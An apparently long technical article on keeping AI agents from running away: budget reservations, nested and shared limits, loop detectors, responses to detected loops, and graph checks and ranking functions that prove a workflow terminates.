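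Better estimates reduce the waste. A version that adjusts to recent calls reserved a median of 2.11 times the actual cost. Asking the provider to count the tokens first lowered this to between 1.0 and 1.1 times, but added about 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to every call. That delay is easier to accept in an overnight coding job than in a customer chat.

Reasoning models are harder to price because providers also charge for reasoning tokens that the user never sees. Khan reports that these hidden tokens can amount to 5 to 50 times the visible answer, and that a limit on output length doesn't always cover them. At $15 per million output tokens, a 500-token answer costs 0.75 cents. If the model writes 10,000 hidden tokens first, the same answer costs 15.75 cents, so a harness that reserved 1 cent has set aside too little.

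Khan recommends that developers use the provider's own limit on reasoning and include its full amount in the reservation. The cap can then hold, but this makes reservations even larger. On tasks with extended reasoning, Khan observed reservations of 12 to 40 times the actual cost.

The final step also depends on the provider's usage report. If a connection breaks while a reply is arriving, the harness may never receive the report. Khan simulated providers that under-reported usage, with 1,000 sessions for each case. When the provider reported half the true cost, 666 sessions exceeded the budget. When it reported a fifth, all 1,000 exceeded it, by an average of 138%. In a matched simulation of the one-fifth case, checking against the true bill every three calls reduced the average overrun to 23%.

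These simulations show how strongly the cap depends on the provider's report, but not how often those reports are wrong. They also cover only model calls. To limit spending on rented servers like the DN42 scanner's, the harness would have to reserve the cost of each server, including the hours it might run, before the agent creates it, and delete the server when the money runs out.

### Nested limits multiply

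Suppose a manager may take 10 turns and start 3 workers on each one. Each worker may take 25 steps, and the harness may try each step up to 3 times. All four numbers look modest, but together they allow

10 × 3 × 25 × 3 = 2,250 worker calls.

At the coding example's rates, the input for a 25-step worker costs about $3.63 without caching. Thirty workers would cost $109, or $326 if the provider charged for three full attempts at every step. The manager's turns would add a little more.

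Retries are easy to overlook because they may be in a different part of the system. Temporal makes software that keeps long jobs running through crashes, and its *LangGraph integration* gives sample settings of 30 seconds and 3 attempts for each step of a graph. If one graph step contains a worker's entire run, a failure near the end can make the worker repeat all 25 of its own steps. Adding this retry rule to the existing one raises the maximum from 2,250 calls to 6,750.

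The 30-second limit has the same weakness. If the original 2,250 calls ran one after another and each took just under 30 seconds, the job could last almost 19 hours without any call exceeding the limit.

Lowering each limit isn't a good solution. The worst case assumes that every worker needs every step and every retry, but a normal job might have 10 workers that take 8 steps each, for 80 calls. If the limits were low enough to keep the worst case near 80 calls, a worker with an unusually hard problem couldn't finish it.

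One allowance shared by the manager, the workers and all their retries avoids this. With 300 calls for the whole job, one worker could take 60 if the others finished early, but the total still couldn't exceed 300. The limit would hold even if someone later added another layer of workers or another retry rule, as long as every call passed through the same counter. Individual limits are still useful, because they can stop one bad worker before it uses up the shared allowance.

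### When workers spend the same money

When workers share an allowance, there is again a risk that they check the balance at the same time and together overspend. Khan tested this race with three workers running at once on Claude Haiku 4.5. Each call cost 0.023 cents and needed a reservation of 0.031 cents. In most tests, the budget was 0.060 cents, enough to pay for two calls but not three.

| Design | Budget | Calls allowed, of 3 | Average spending | Runs over budget |
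|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared Python counter without a lock | 0.060¢ | 3 | 0.069¢ | 30 of 30 |
| Shared Python counter with a lock | 0.060¢ | 1 | 0.023¢ | 0 of 30 |
| Separate budgets in Rust | 0.060¢ | 0 | 0¢ | 0 of 30 |
| Separate budgets in Rust | 0.100¢ | 3 | 0.069¢ | 0 of 30 |
| Shared Rust counter with a lock | 0.060¢ | 1 | 0.001¢ | 0 of 30 |

Without a lock, all three workers read the full budget, made their calls and recorded the cost afterwards. A lock lets only one worker use the counter at a time. The harness has to hold the lock while it checks the budget and subtracts the reservation. If it released the lock in between, another worker could read the old balance and the workers could overspend again.

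The harness doesn't need to hold the lock during the model call, so the workers can still run in parallel. Spending is much lower in the last row because that test used a shorter prompt. This difference weakens the cost comparison but not the finding that the lock worked.

Splitting the money in advance also prevents the race, but in the third row each worker's share was 0.020 cents, less than the reservation for a single call, so none did any work. The locked Python counter allowed one call, although the budget could have paid for two. A harness that made refused workers wait could have allowed a second call after the first had settled, because 0.037 cents would have remained.

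Khan's library makes this mistake harder by using Rust's rule that a value can have only one owner. When a program gives a budget to a worker, ownership moves to that worker, and the compiler rejects any later line that uses or copies the original. Khan wrote three Rust versions of the faulty Python design, and none of them compiled.

Rust therefore guards against a programmer forgetting to lock the counter, a plausible mistake in a large system, but its cap is no tighter than a properly locked counter's. Khan's survey found no major agent framework written in Rust, so most teams can't get this benefit. The compiler's protection also covers only one program. Workers on several machines would need a shared service that checks the balance and reserves the money in one indivisible operation.

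The same race can occur in a proxy that adds up costs only after each call, because it can approve several requests before adding any of their costs to the total.

A shared budget limits total spending but may not divide the money fairly. In the Rig test, Khan let four workers draw on a common pool. They stayed within the 5-cent budget, but one made 11 calls and another only 2, because the pool served requests in the order they arrived. Equal shares would prevent one worker from taking most of the money but would leave some of it unused. A reasonable compromise is to give each worker a small share, return what it doesn't use to the pool, and let workers request more if they need it.

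### When a limit stops useful work

The main objection to these caps is that they can stop good runs that take a long time. LangChain warns that complex graphs may reach the step limit without any infinite loop. In the earlier study of malicious tools, a limit of five consecutive tool turns interrupted all 60 legitimate tasks. A cap that suits a small bug fix would stop an agent moving a large program to another programming language, which might need thousands of turns.

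This is a good argument against setting one low limit for every task, but not against having a limit. A limit only has to be finite and enforced. Someone who expects a job to cost $200 could set a limit of $500, which would not affect the job if it went as planned. The same limit would have reduced the accounting agent's loss by 99%.

Past runs are the best guide to setting a turn cap. A team could record how many turns successful runs of each type took, then set the cap somewhat above the longest ordinary run. Suppose 990 out of 1,000 successful login fixes finished within 45 turns. A cap of 45 would have stopped the other 10, so 60 might be a better choice. Without such records, a team has to rely on rough advice. *Max iterations exceeded*, from the data software company Narrative, suggests 3 rounds for trivial requests and says that multi-step research often needs 8 to 15.

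Records from a system that already has a cap are misleading. If the cap was 30 turns, every recorded success took 30 or fewer, so 30 will seem to be enough. The team should count the runs that the cap stopped and occasionally let some continue past it under supervision.

Whether another turn is worth its cost also depends on the value of the task. On turn 30 of the coding example, the input costs about 32 cents. If a finished fix is worth $20, the turn pays for itself when its chance of finishing the job is above 1.6%. By turn 100, the input costs $1.02 and the chance has to be above about 5%. This rule is a little too strict, because a turn that doesn't finish the job can still bring it closer. But it explains why a team might accept a long run for a valuable task and refuse it for a trivial one.

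A cap can also start low and rise as the agent passes checks that it can't edit. Zhang and colleagues' version of this policy led to 22 completed workflows, compared with 13 under a fixed cap, though it also allowed more spending. The increases need a limit of their own, or an agent could keep earning small ones forever.

Where no automatic check exists, a person can decide how the agent should proceed. LangGraph, for example, can pause a run until someone answers. A paused agent makes no model calls, so a slow reply costs little, whereas an agent that only sends an alert can keep spending until someone responds. Reed Albergotti's agent would have cost him far less if it had paused after $20 and waited for him to return from Europe.

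### Stopping with something to show for it

Developers complain that agents often lose their work when they hit a limit, which makes limits harder to accept. In *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent*, a question on LangChain's forum, nirgi wants to stop an agent before it reaches the limit because the error returns none of the intermediate results. *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a post on OpenAI's forum, describes the same problem in a run that had apparently completed some of its work. The poster tried to catch the error and run one more round, but got the same error again. Neither post shows how common the problem is, but it follows directly from raising an error instead of returning a result.

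Checkpoints, which are saved copies of the agent's state, reduce the work lost when a run stops. LangGraph can save one after every super-step, so a crash or a limit loses at most the step in progress. When the run resumes, that step starts again from the beginning and could repeat a refund or an email, so LangChain advises developers to make steps safe to repeat.

Resuming also needs a limit. LangGraph counts steps within a single run, so a program that automatically started a new run from the last checkpoint after every error could continue indefinitely. The harness should record with the checkpoint how many turns and how much money have been used, and subtract them from the next run's allowance.

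The other part of the solution is to keep the last turn for a report. In LangChain's *How to return state before hitting recursion limit*, the graph tracks how many steps remain, so the program can return its state and end normally before the limit causes an error. The harness can then ask the model for a summary. It should turn off the tools for this call, because otherwise the model may use its final turn to request another test run.

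The money for the report has to be in reserve too. Let F be the estimated cost of that last call. The harness should then accept an ordinary call only if

S + R + r + F ≤ B.

In the coding example, a $5 budget pays for the input of 29 turns and leaves about 21 cents. A summary based on the full history would cost 32 cents, so the run would end without one. With the reserve, the agent works for 28 turns and uses turn 29 to write its summary instead of doing more work.

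As a simpler alternative, OpenAI's SDK can return a prepared answer when the agent reaches its turn limit. The sample answer says the agent couldn't finish and asks the user to narrow the request. This is better than an error message, but it doesn't mention what the agent completed.

The harness can add that information from its own log, without another model call. For a coding agent, the harness could save the edits separately from the main version of the program and list the changed files and latest test results. This also works when the model is the problem and would probably write a poor summary. For an agent that sends emails or makes payments, the log should list every action that went through, so that whoever continues the job doesn't repeat them.

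## How can a harness tell a stuck agent from a slow one?

A budget stops a stuck agent only after the agent has used it up. A loop detector can stop the agent sooner by checking the record of the run for repetition or lack of progress. But a slow agent can leave the same record as a stuck one. For example, an agent that checks six times whether a build has finished may be waiting for a build that crashed or for one that will finish in a minute.

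### Counting identical calls

The simplest detector counts how often the agent makes the same tool call. OpenDev, the terminal coding agent that Bui described in March 2026, does this with fingerprints. The harness passes the tool's name and arguments through MD5, a function that turns any text into a short code. Identical calls get identical codes, and even a one-letter change almost certainly produces a different one. The harness keeps the codes of the 20 latest calls and reacts when one of them appears three times:

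```
recent = list that keeps only the latest 20 codes
warned = empty set

before each tool call:
    sort the arguments by name
    code = MD5(tool name + arguments)
    add code to recent
    if code appears fewer than 3 times in recent:
        run the call
    else if code is not in warned:
        add code to warned
        skip the call and put a warning in the context
    else:
        pause and ask the user: "Allow" or "Break"?
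```

If the user chooses "Allow", the call runs once and detection resumes. "Break" adds a guidance message and resets the loop. Bui argues that a model can ignore a warning but can't get past a halt. The paper's pseudocode is stricter than its text, because it pauses at the first detection without warning the model first.

OpenDev has a separate set of corrective prompts for failed tool calls. If a call fails and the model replies without making another call, the harness classifies the error, for example as a missing file or a rate limit, and adds advice on how to recover. It sends at most three of these prompts per series of errors. Without that cap, the prompts could themselves cause a loop.

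The three-repeat rule can stop a coding agent from checking its work. If the agent repeats a cycle of editing a file and running the same test command, the third test run triggers the detector. The harness then skips the test that would have shown whether the last edit worked. Bui describes the detector but doesn't report how often this happens or how many real loops it catches.

Comparing results as well as calls avoids this false alarm, as long as the test output changes. In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) count a step as a loop only if the agent repeats an earlier call and gets exactly the same result. They ignore differences in spacing and argument order, which is why the pseudocode sorts the arguments. They tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 300 tasks from CodeGym, a benchmark that turns coding problems into series of tool calls. With the full history in context, 6.6%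 of the agent's actions were loops by this definition, and another 8.9% repeated an earlier call but got a new result. If a detector had flagged every repeated call, more than half of its alarms would have been false.

Results can also differ in ways that don't matter, such as a timestamp in an error message that makes a repeated failure look new. OpenClaw's *Tool-loop detection* explains that its detector ignores details such as a command's duration and process number when comparing results.

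Allowing more repeats before stepping in reduces false alarms but raises the cost of a stuck agent. OpenClaw warns at 10 repeats and blocks at 20. Without caching, the input in the earlier coding example costs about 11 cents for the first three turns and $2.40 for the first twenty. But *CANDID* (2026), a control system for agents that operate a desktop computer, lost almost all its benefit when it reacted to the second repeat. The agent's accuracy fell to 33.04%, compared with 32.82% without the system.

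The loop detector in Crush, another open-source terminal coding agent, can miss a loop because of its exact threshold. The code in *loop_detection.go* checks the last ten steps and reacts if one signature appears more than five times. An agent that strictly alternates between two calls makes each exactly five times in ten steps, so it never triggers the detector.

Some developers do without loop detection. OpenClaw leaves its main detectors off by default and says that flagship models rarely need them. Comments in koda_core's *loop_guard.rs* claim that Claude Code and Codex have no loop detection, although another program's source code is weak evidence for that. According to the same comments, Gemini CLI adds a message when the model makes identical calls in a row and stops the run if this happens again.

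But larger models also repeat themselves. In Chen and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro repeated at least one call with the same result in 21% of tasks, and in 34% when the harness summarized its history. One repeat is far below OpenClaw's threshold of ten, so these figures don't show that OpenClaw's default is wrong.

They do support a second guard, which OpenClaw leaves on. After compressing an overfull history and retrying, the harness checks the next three tool calls and aborts the run if all three have the same tool, arguments and result. However, a user who explicitly sets the main detectors to "false", their default, also switches off this guard.

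### Patterns that exact matching misses

To find alternating calls, the harness can compare each fingerprint with the one two places earlier. If f₁, f₂, … are the fingerprints, an agent is alternating when

fₜ = fₜ₋₂ and fₜ ≠ fₜ₋₁

for several calls in a row. Replacing 2 with a larger number finds longer cycles, but the harness then has to wait longer, since three rounds of a four-step cycle take 12 calls. Chen and colleagues found arguments switching from A to B and back in only about 3% of tasks, but the odds of failure in those tasks were about three times as high as in the others.

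Reworded calls are harder. A harness could use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For two embeddings a and b, the usual measure of similarity is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

which is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts are unrelated. The harness would raise an alarm when several recent calls all scored above, say, 0.9.

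An agent doing useful work often produces similar wording from one step to the next. Looking up order 4417 and then order 4418 produces nearly the same text, as does reading one page of a file after another. There seems to be no published evaluation of a loop detector that uses embeddings, and the closest evidence is discouraging. Chen and colleagues counted calls to the same tool that had slightly different arguments, or different arguments but the same result. These near-duplicates appeared in 76% of tasks with the full history, and they were more common in tasks the agent solved than in those it failed.

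lean_ctx's *loop_detection.rs* has a cruder answer to reworded searches. It tracks search commands such as "grep" and "find" as one group, so changing the words doesn't reset the count. An agent exploring a large program for the first time could plausibly run into the same limit.

A harness can check whether the work has changed instead of looking at calls. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) uses fixed rules for a coding agent that check for signs such as the same command failing in the same way, or the agent rereading material without making an edit. *AgentLoop* (2026) represents a request's requirements as slots and uses new evidence from tools to decide whether to continue. For the shop's agent, "delivery date" would be a slot that would still be empty after five lookups.

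An agent can keep changing things without making progress, though. It may also read files for twenty turns before it makes a good edit. For the agent caught between two contradictory tests, the harness could record the lowest number of failing tests so far and count the turns since that number last fell. If the number of failures goes 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, the agent has made no progress since its second attempt.

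Finally, the harness can use another model to judge whether the agent is stuck. *TokenEconomizer* (2026), a system for controlling the cost of coding agents, does this only after a fixed rule has flagged a possible loop. The judge model receives the agent's last 24 actions and counts of edits, errors and test runs, but no file contents. Its instructions are to let the agent continue if there is any sign of progress. Using the judge only after a flag saves money, since most turns don't need it. The judge can correct the rule's false alarms, but it can't catch loops that the rule misses.

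### Four short runs

The following runs of six calls show where each kind of detector goes wrong.

```
Repeated lookup:   lookup(4417) -> empty, six times
Alternating calls: read(login.py) -> same text
                   test(login)    -> same failure, three times each
Reworded search:   search("password reset email")   -> nothing
                   search("reset password message") -> nothing
                   ... and four more versions
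Build polling:     build_status(812) -> running, five times
                   build_status(812) -> passed
```

The table shows the call at which each detector would react. The first three agents are stuck, and the last one is only waiting. Chen and colleagues describe the rule used by OpenHands, another open-source coding agent. The rule of five calls in a row comes from *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026). The last three rows are simple versions of the methods above.

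| Detector | Repeated lookup | Alternating calls | Reworded search | Build polling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same call 3 times in the latest 20 (OpenDev) | Caught at 3 | Caught at 5 | Missed | False alarm at 3 |
| Same call 5 times in a row | Caught at 5 | Missed | Missed | False alarm at 5 |
| Same call and result 4 times in a row (OpenHands) | Caught at 4 | Missed | Missed | False alarm at 4 |
| Two calls alternating for 3 rounds | Missed | Caught at 6 | Missed | No alarm |
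| Wording close to two earlier calls | Caught at 3 | Caught at 5 | Probably caught at 3 | False alarm at 3 |
| No file edited and no task item finished in 5 calls | Caught at 5 | Caught at 5 | Caught at 5 | False alarm at 5 |

Every detector that catches the repeated lookup also raises a false alarm on the build, because the two records have the same form until the build passes. Only the meaning of "running" distinguishes them, so a judge model would have a better chance of telling them apart than a fixed rule would.

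Better tools would help more. If the status tool returned "running, 40% done", a detector that compares results would trigger only if the percentage stopped changing. Better still, the harness can provide a tool that waits for the build in ordinary code, with a time limit, and calls the model only once at the end, so the agent has no reason to poll.

A harness can also avoid flagging slow polling by counting identical calls within a set period. The settings guide *loop detection* describes a default limit of three identical calls in 30 seconds, which an agent checking a build once a minute would never reach. But the limit would miss a stuck agent whose tool takes 20 seconds to respond.

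### What to do after an alarm

A harness can tell the agent that it is repeating itself, block the repeated call, return to an earlier state, ask a person or stop the run. Chen and colleagues compared several of these responses on the CodeGym tasks. Their harness summarized the history whenever it passed 4,096 tokens, and each run could last at most 30 rounds.

| Response | Tasks solved | Steps per task | Tokens per task |
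|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1% | 15.0 | 23,900 |
| Remind the agent that it is stuck | 23.7% | 14.9 | 23,200 |
| Have the agent criticize its own work | 24.3% | 14.6 | 24,100 |
| Refuse every repeated call | 25.3% | 14.7 | 24,900 |
| End the run | 21.7% | 13.1 | 21,600 |

None of these responses helped much. Ending the run saved about 10% of the tokens, but the agent also solved fewer tasks, so the tokens per solved task rose from about 95,000 to just under 100,000. Each response was tested in only one run of 300 tasks, and chance alone could explain differences of two or three percentage points. The 30-round limit also kept the loops short. Stopping a loop that would otherwise last for days would save far more tokens.

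**Telling the agent** worked much better in *RADAgent* (2026), which uses open models to process genetic data. Its reminder fired 14 times in six sessions and ended the loop 12 times. The model tended to repeat a call after finishing its task, and the reminder made it write a summary. A CodeGym agent that gets a reminder still has to work out what to try instead, which probably explains the difference.

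*RADAgent* also tested the reminder on two artificial clients, one programmed to stop looping when reminded and the other to keep looping regardless. This test shows that the harness worked, but not how real models respond.

*Wink* (2026) reports an even higher success rate for coding agents, with 90.93% recovering after a single intervention. This figure covers several kinds of misbehavior, not just loops, and relies on a model's judgment of whether the problem returned within the next 15 steps. The model's recovery verdicts were correct 85.71% of the time, so the true rate could be as low as about 78%. Some of those agents might also have recovered without help.

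**Blocking repeated calls** stops the tool from running again, but it doesn't stop the model from proposing them. Qwen3-8B proposed a repeated call in 71.3% of tasks with the blocker on and 69.8% with it off. The owner still pays for the model to write each blocked call. The blocker is also dangerous for polling because it returns the earlier result. An agent waiting for a build would keep receiving "running" after the build had passed.

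Returning to a checkpoint restores the files and context from before the loop. This removes the repetitive text but also the evidence that the approach failed, so the harness has to add a note about the failure. It does not undo refunds, emails or other outside actions.

Asking a person whether the agent is stuck works best when the question includes the results of the repeated calls. Someone who sees only that the agent has called `build_status` three times can't tell whether to allow a fourth call. People who get frequent false alarms also learn to click "Allow" without reading.

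Stopping the run is the only response to a loop that a model can't ignore, but it also ends runs that would have recovered. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed in 48% of the runs that contained a loop and 12% of those that didn't, so a harness that stopped at the first exact repeat would have ended many runs that went on to succeed. It is also hard to judge a loop detector by whether the task finally succeeds, because an intervention can break a real loop in a task that later fails for another reason. *CANDID* uses this measure to label 26 of its loop interventions as true positives and 148 as false positives.

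These results support escalating from a specific message to a firm stop. *Failure as a Process* (2026) found that coding agents typically keep working after an error they can no longer recover from, and it recommends capping recovery effort.

The final stop is a behavioral circuit breaker, which is triggered by repetition. An ordinary circuit breaker cuts off a service after a series of errors. According to the documentation of *tool-loop-guard*, a small software library, neither an ordinary breaker nor a time limit on each call catches an agent whose repeated calls all succeed. OpenClaw sets its overall breaker at 30 calls without progress, but publishes no detection or false-alarm rates alongside these settings.

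Chen and colleagues had more success when they used detected loops to train the model. For each loop, they paired the repeated call, as a bad example, with the agent's first action that broke the loop, as a good one. Training on 8,000 such pairs cut the share of tasks with a loop from 57.3% to 6.1% and tokens per task by 47%, while Qwen3-8B solved about as many tasks as before. The larger Qwen3-32B solved 44.8% of tasks, up from 37.7%.

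Part of the reduction comes from the trained model finishing sooner. At points where the original model had looped, the share of final answers rose from 3.6% to 24% after training. This did not lower the success rate on the 164 tasks where the trained model answered fastest, as both versions succeeded in 30.1% of runs. But loops remained common in some other environments, and the method requires access to the model's weights.

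### Why a fresh agent can start the loop again

A harness may respond to a stuck agent by starting a new one on the same task. The new agent has the same model, instructions and tools, but no record of what failed, so it may well begin with the same call. Chen and colleagues tested a milder loss of history. They took 300 histories just after compression and sampled the next action with and without the record of the latest completed call. Qwen3-8B repeated that call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it.

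Restarting an agent may also reset the detector's count. OpenClaw counts repeats separately for each run so that scheduled jobs don't inherit old counts, which is sensible for a job that checks for new mail every hour. But if a supervising program restarts the shop's agent whenever it has looked up order 4417 three times, the lookups never end, even though the detector works correctly in each run.

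A fresh start can help when the loop arose by chance. *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, a post on Google's developer forum, describes an agent that called its tool successfully and then kept going, in some cases for 37 hours. When run again a few minutes later, the same prompt finished within seconds. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance of getting stuck, the chance of three in a row getting stuck would be under 3%. But restarting won't help when the cause persists. If the warehouse has set no delivery date, for example, every attempt will fail. A harness can't always tell these cases apart, so restarts, like resumed runs, should draw on the original budget.

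The new agent also needs a summary that lists the failed attempts. At points where the original agent had looped, a one-line note worked almost as well as the full record. Qwen3-8B repeated the call in 17.6% of samples with the note, 15.3% with the record and 43.3% with neither. The benefit was less reliable over a whole run, where agents whose summaries included a list or trace of past actions still looped in 52 to 63% of tasks.

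A note can also discourage useful checks. Chen and colleagues examined cases where retrying a call was reasonable because its result had changed before. The model retried in 51.7% of samples when it had the full record, but in only 20.6% when it had a note of what the call would return. A note about a build that is still running should therefore state that the status may change and when to check again.

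## Can dangerous cycles be found or ruled out before an agent runs?

Many dangerous cycles can be found or ruled out before an agent runs. If a developer decides in advance which step may follow which, every cycle among those steps appears in a diagram of the workflow, and the developer can remove it or put a counter on it. A loop detector can only catch a cycle after the agent starts repeating itself. Fixing the allowed steps in advance makes the agent somewhat less flexible, and the checks only cover routes visible in the program.

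### Restricting where work can go

The simplest routing check is a fixed table of allowed transitions. The model may propose any next step, but the harness refuses any transition that isn't in the table. *Graph-Based Agentic AI with LangGraph* (2026) describes a common implementation, in which a routing function reads the saved state, including the retry count, and picks a named step such as "execute", "repair" or "finalize".

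A fixed table prevents an agent from taking a route that nobody foresaw, even when it is the right one. A missing row can also make an otherwise successful run fail. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker, APSIS, that found a missing row in LangChain. When every pending tool call already had a result, the router sent control back to the model, but the default table had no row for that transition, so the program crashed. The maintainers added the row.

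A table doesn't rule out cycles either, because the shop may need both "refunds to delivery" and "delivery to refunds". The harness can break this loop by forbidding an agent to return a case to its sender without new information. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) describes a handoff record with fields for the sender, the recipient's role, the change, the evidence and any unresolved items. If the delivery agent sent back order 4417 with no change and no new evidence, the harness could pass the case to a person. The fields should point to stored records or file versions, because an agent can reword an old finding to make it look new. The rule also prevents an agent from asking for a second opinion on the same evidence, and it doesn't stop the loop between the writer and the critic, because their drafts change every time.

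A hop counter does stop them. Each task carries a number, say 6, and the harness subtracts one at every handoff and sends the task to a person at zero. A job that needs seven handoffs can't finish without help. The harness also needs a rule for when an agent splits a task. The tree of workers stays small if the helpers share the remaining count, but if each of four helpers receives a full copy, five hops are enough to produce the tree of 1,364 workers described earlier.

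Banning delegation by workers removes the tree. One way to do this in CrewAI is to turn off the allow_delegation setting. Hou and colleagues cite a 2024 bug report from a CrewAI user titled "allow_delegation=True leading to infinite loop". Under the ban, a worker that finds its task is two tasks must go back to the manager, which takes extra turns. The ban also doesn't prevent the manager from assigning the same job forever.

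The strictest option is an acyclic graph, in which no route leads back to an earlier step, so each step starts at most once. This suits a pipeline that fetches a report, summarizes it, translates it and sends it, but the translator can't send a bad summary back for revision. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) discusses the Graph Harness, which excludes such returns because they would break its proof of termination, and instead retries a step in place or issues a new plan. A developer can also allow limited repair by copying steps, so that coder 1 leads to tester 1, then to coder 2 and tester 2, but this fixes the number of attempts in advance.

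### Finding a cycle and proving that it ends

Coding agents usually need to send work back. Here is a small graph in which a planner assigns a fix, a coder writes it and a tester checks it:

```
planner  ------ task ------>  coder
coder    ------ patch ----->  tester
tester   -- tests failed -->  coder
tester   -- tests passed -->  end
```

The cycle is easy to see here, but the following method also works on a graph with hundreds of steps. Pick a step, such as the coder, and make two lists:

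- Steps that work can reach from the coder: tester, end and, by way of the tester, the coder again.
- Steps from which work can reach the coder: planner, tester and the coder itself.

The coder and the tester are on both lists, so each can reach the other. They belong to the same strongly connected component, which is a set of steps that can all reach each other and that no other step could join. The planner isn't in this component because nothing leads back to it. A component with two or more steps always contains a cycle, and so does a single step with an arrow to itself. A graph with neither is acyclic.

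"Tests passed" is an exit from this cycle but not a bound, because nothing in the graph forces the tester to take that arrow. The developer can add a bound by putting a counter on the return arrow:

```
repairs_left = 3

after each test run:
    if the tests passed:
        go to end
    else if repairs_left is 0:
        go to report
    else:
        subtract 1 from repairs_left
        go to coder
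```

To prove that this version stops, we need a whole number that falls with every transition and can't go below zero. *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination* (2026) gives the general method, in which a ranking function assigns such a value to every state of a program. Let c be the number of repairs left. One ranking function for this graph is:

| State | Value |
|---|---|
| Planner | 9 |
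| Coder, with c repairs left | 2c + 2 |
| Tester, with c repairs left | 2c + 1 |
| End or report | 0 |

The value starts at 9 with the planner and falls to 8 when the planner hands over to the coder, with c = 3 repairs left. Moving from coder to tester lowers it by 1. When the tester sends work back, c falls by 1, so the value also falls by 1, from 2c + 1 to 2(c − 1) + 2 = 2c. Moving to the end or the report lowers it to 0. The run can therefore make at most nine transitions, whatever the models write, and the coder starts at most four times.

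The value has to be a whole number because a fractional value can keep falling forever without reaching zero. If a harness halved the remaining allowance on each pass, the allowance would go from 8 to 4, 2, 1, ½, ¼ and so on, and the loop would never stop.

The proof also assumes that each visit to a step ends, so the coder needs its own limit, say 20 turns per visit. With only that limit, the outer cycle could still repeat forever, as in the earlier manager-worker example, because the coder gets another 20 turns whenever the tester returns the patch.

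With both limits, we can track the pair (repairs left, coder turns left) and compare pairs by the first number, then by the second if the first numbers are equal. A turn lowers the pair from (3, 20) to (3, 19). A return might change it from (3, 5) to (2, 20), which is also lower because the first number fell. The coder can use at most 4 × 20 = 80 turns in total.

Bhardwaj and colleagues extend this argument to larger graphs in which a failed step can send work back to an earlier one. If the whole run may have R rounds of repair, and steps 1 to k allow m₁ to m_k attempts per round, the total number of attempts is at most

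(R + 1)(m₁ + m₂ + … + m_k).

If the planner gets one attempt and the coder and tester get two each, an initial round plus three repair rounds gives an upper bound of 4 × 5 = 20 attempts. The true maximum is 17, because a repair doesn't rerun the planner, but a developer can work out the simpler figure from the settings before anyone authorizes the run.

The proof requires one repair allowance for the whole run. If each step had its own allowance, refilled whenever the step restarted, two steps could send work back to each other forever without either running out. The count also has to survive a restart of the program, so Bhardwaj and colleagues read it from a saved log. When they removed that safeguard to check whether their tests would notice, the test run never ended.

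An agent loop with a cycle limit also needs a plan for work that is unfinished when it reaches the limit. In a patient-monitoring example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an advisor and a safety critic get two cycles, after which the supervisor ends the loop and flags the case for human review.

A limit written into the code may never take effect. APSIS found one project whose step limit was in code the loop could not reach. In another, a counter of subagent failures reset to zero whenever the program wrapped the subagent again, so it never reached its cap. The maintainers of both projects have since fixed these bugs.

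### What a graph checker can prove

Software can do this kind of analysis automatically. Agentproof, which Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026), in *Agentproof*, describe, extracts the graph from programs built with LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen or Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), and then checks six properties:

1. The start can reach every exit.
2. Every step that the start can reach can itself reach an exit.
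3. No step except an exit is a dead end.
4. Every arrow out of a router has a condition.
5. The graph includes a step for human approval, if the developer requires one.
6. Every tool step declares which tools it uses.

When a check fails, Agentproof can show a path that leads to the problem. In one example, a developer added a step that drafts replies to ordinary emails but forgot to connect it to the step that sends them. Urgent emails still went out, so a test that used only urgent ones would have missed the fault.

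Agentproof can also check rules about order, such as "after drafting an email, get human review before drafting another". It tracks the position in the graph together with the state of the rule, such as "no draft waiting" or "draft waiting for review". If some path leads to a second draft while the first is still waiting, the agent can break the rule. With 15 such rules, this search found every violation of two common types that random test runs had found, plus a missing email review that those runs had missed by chance.

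Xavier and colleagues tried the checker on 18 workflows. Five had structural defects. In one of these, a group of brainstorming agents took turns forever because no route led to the exit. Ten of the 18 had no human approval step, though some of them may not have needed one. The researchers wrote all the workflows themselves and planted typical mistakes, so they don't present these counts as rates for real projects.

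The second property does not rule out runaway loops, because it requires only that every step can reach the end. The planner, coder and tester graph passes this check even without a counter, though a run may never reach the end.

APSIS has the same limitation in many cases. Its rule for runaway loops looks for a strongly connected component without a suitable exit, although for workflows made in a visual editor it requires an explicit loop block. In one example, a research workflow's "analyze" step leads to "verify", which always leads back to "analyze". According to Chen and colleagues, a loop like this cost $47,000, when a bounded run should have cost under $50.

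In a test on 135 faulty workflows from real bug reports, each paired with its repaired version, APSIS detected 84% of the faulty workflows and raised false alarms on 8% of the repaired ones. The frameworks' own validators accepted all 135 faulty workflows. Three language models that judged the same workflows detected 77 to 88% of the faulty ones, but they also flagged 49 to 67% of the repaired versions. Besides loops, the test set covers many other kinds of fault, such as lost data and misrouted messages. APSIS detected 81% of the faulty workflows in the group that includes stalled and runaway workflows.

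### Searching code for loops without a bound

IAL-Scan, the tool from *When Agents Do Not Stop*, checks for bounds as well as exits. (IAL stands for "infinite agentic loop".) It analyzes Python projects without running them:

1. It records the loops, model calls, tool calls, growing histories, exits and limits in the code. It also adds connections that a framework creates without a direct call, such as a LangGraph transition or a handoff.
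2. It builds a graph from these facts and finds the strongly connected components. It leaves out exits and limits at this stage, because they describe how repetition might stop rather than how it happens.
3. It keeps a component only if the agent can enter it and if each pass can make a costly call or add to stored data. It drops ordinary loops, such as those that read a list page by page.
4. It works out what decides whether the loop continues, such as a model's reply or a tool's error, and whether any limit covers the whole path.
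5. A language model reviews what is left. It can only discard candidates, and the code has to support its reason.

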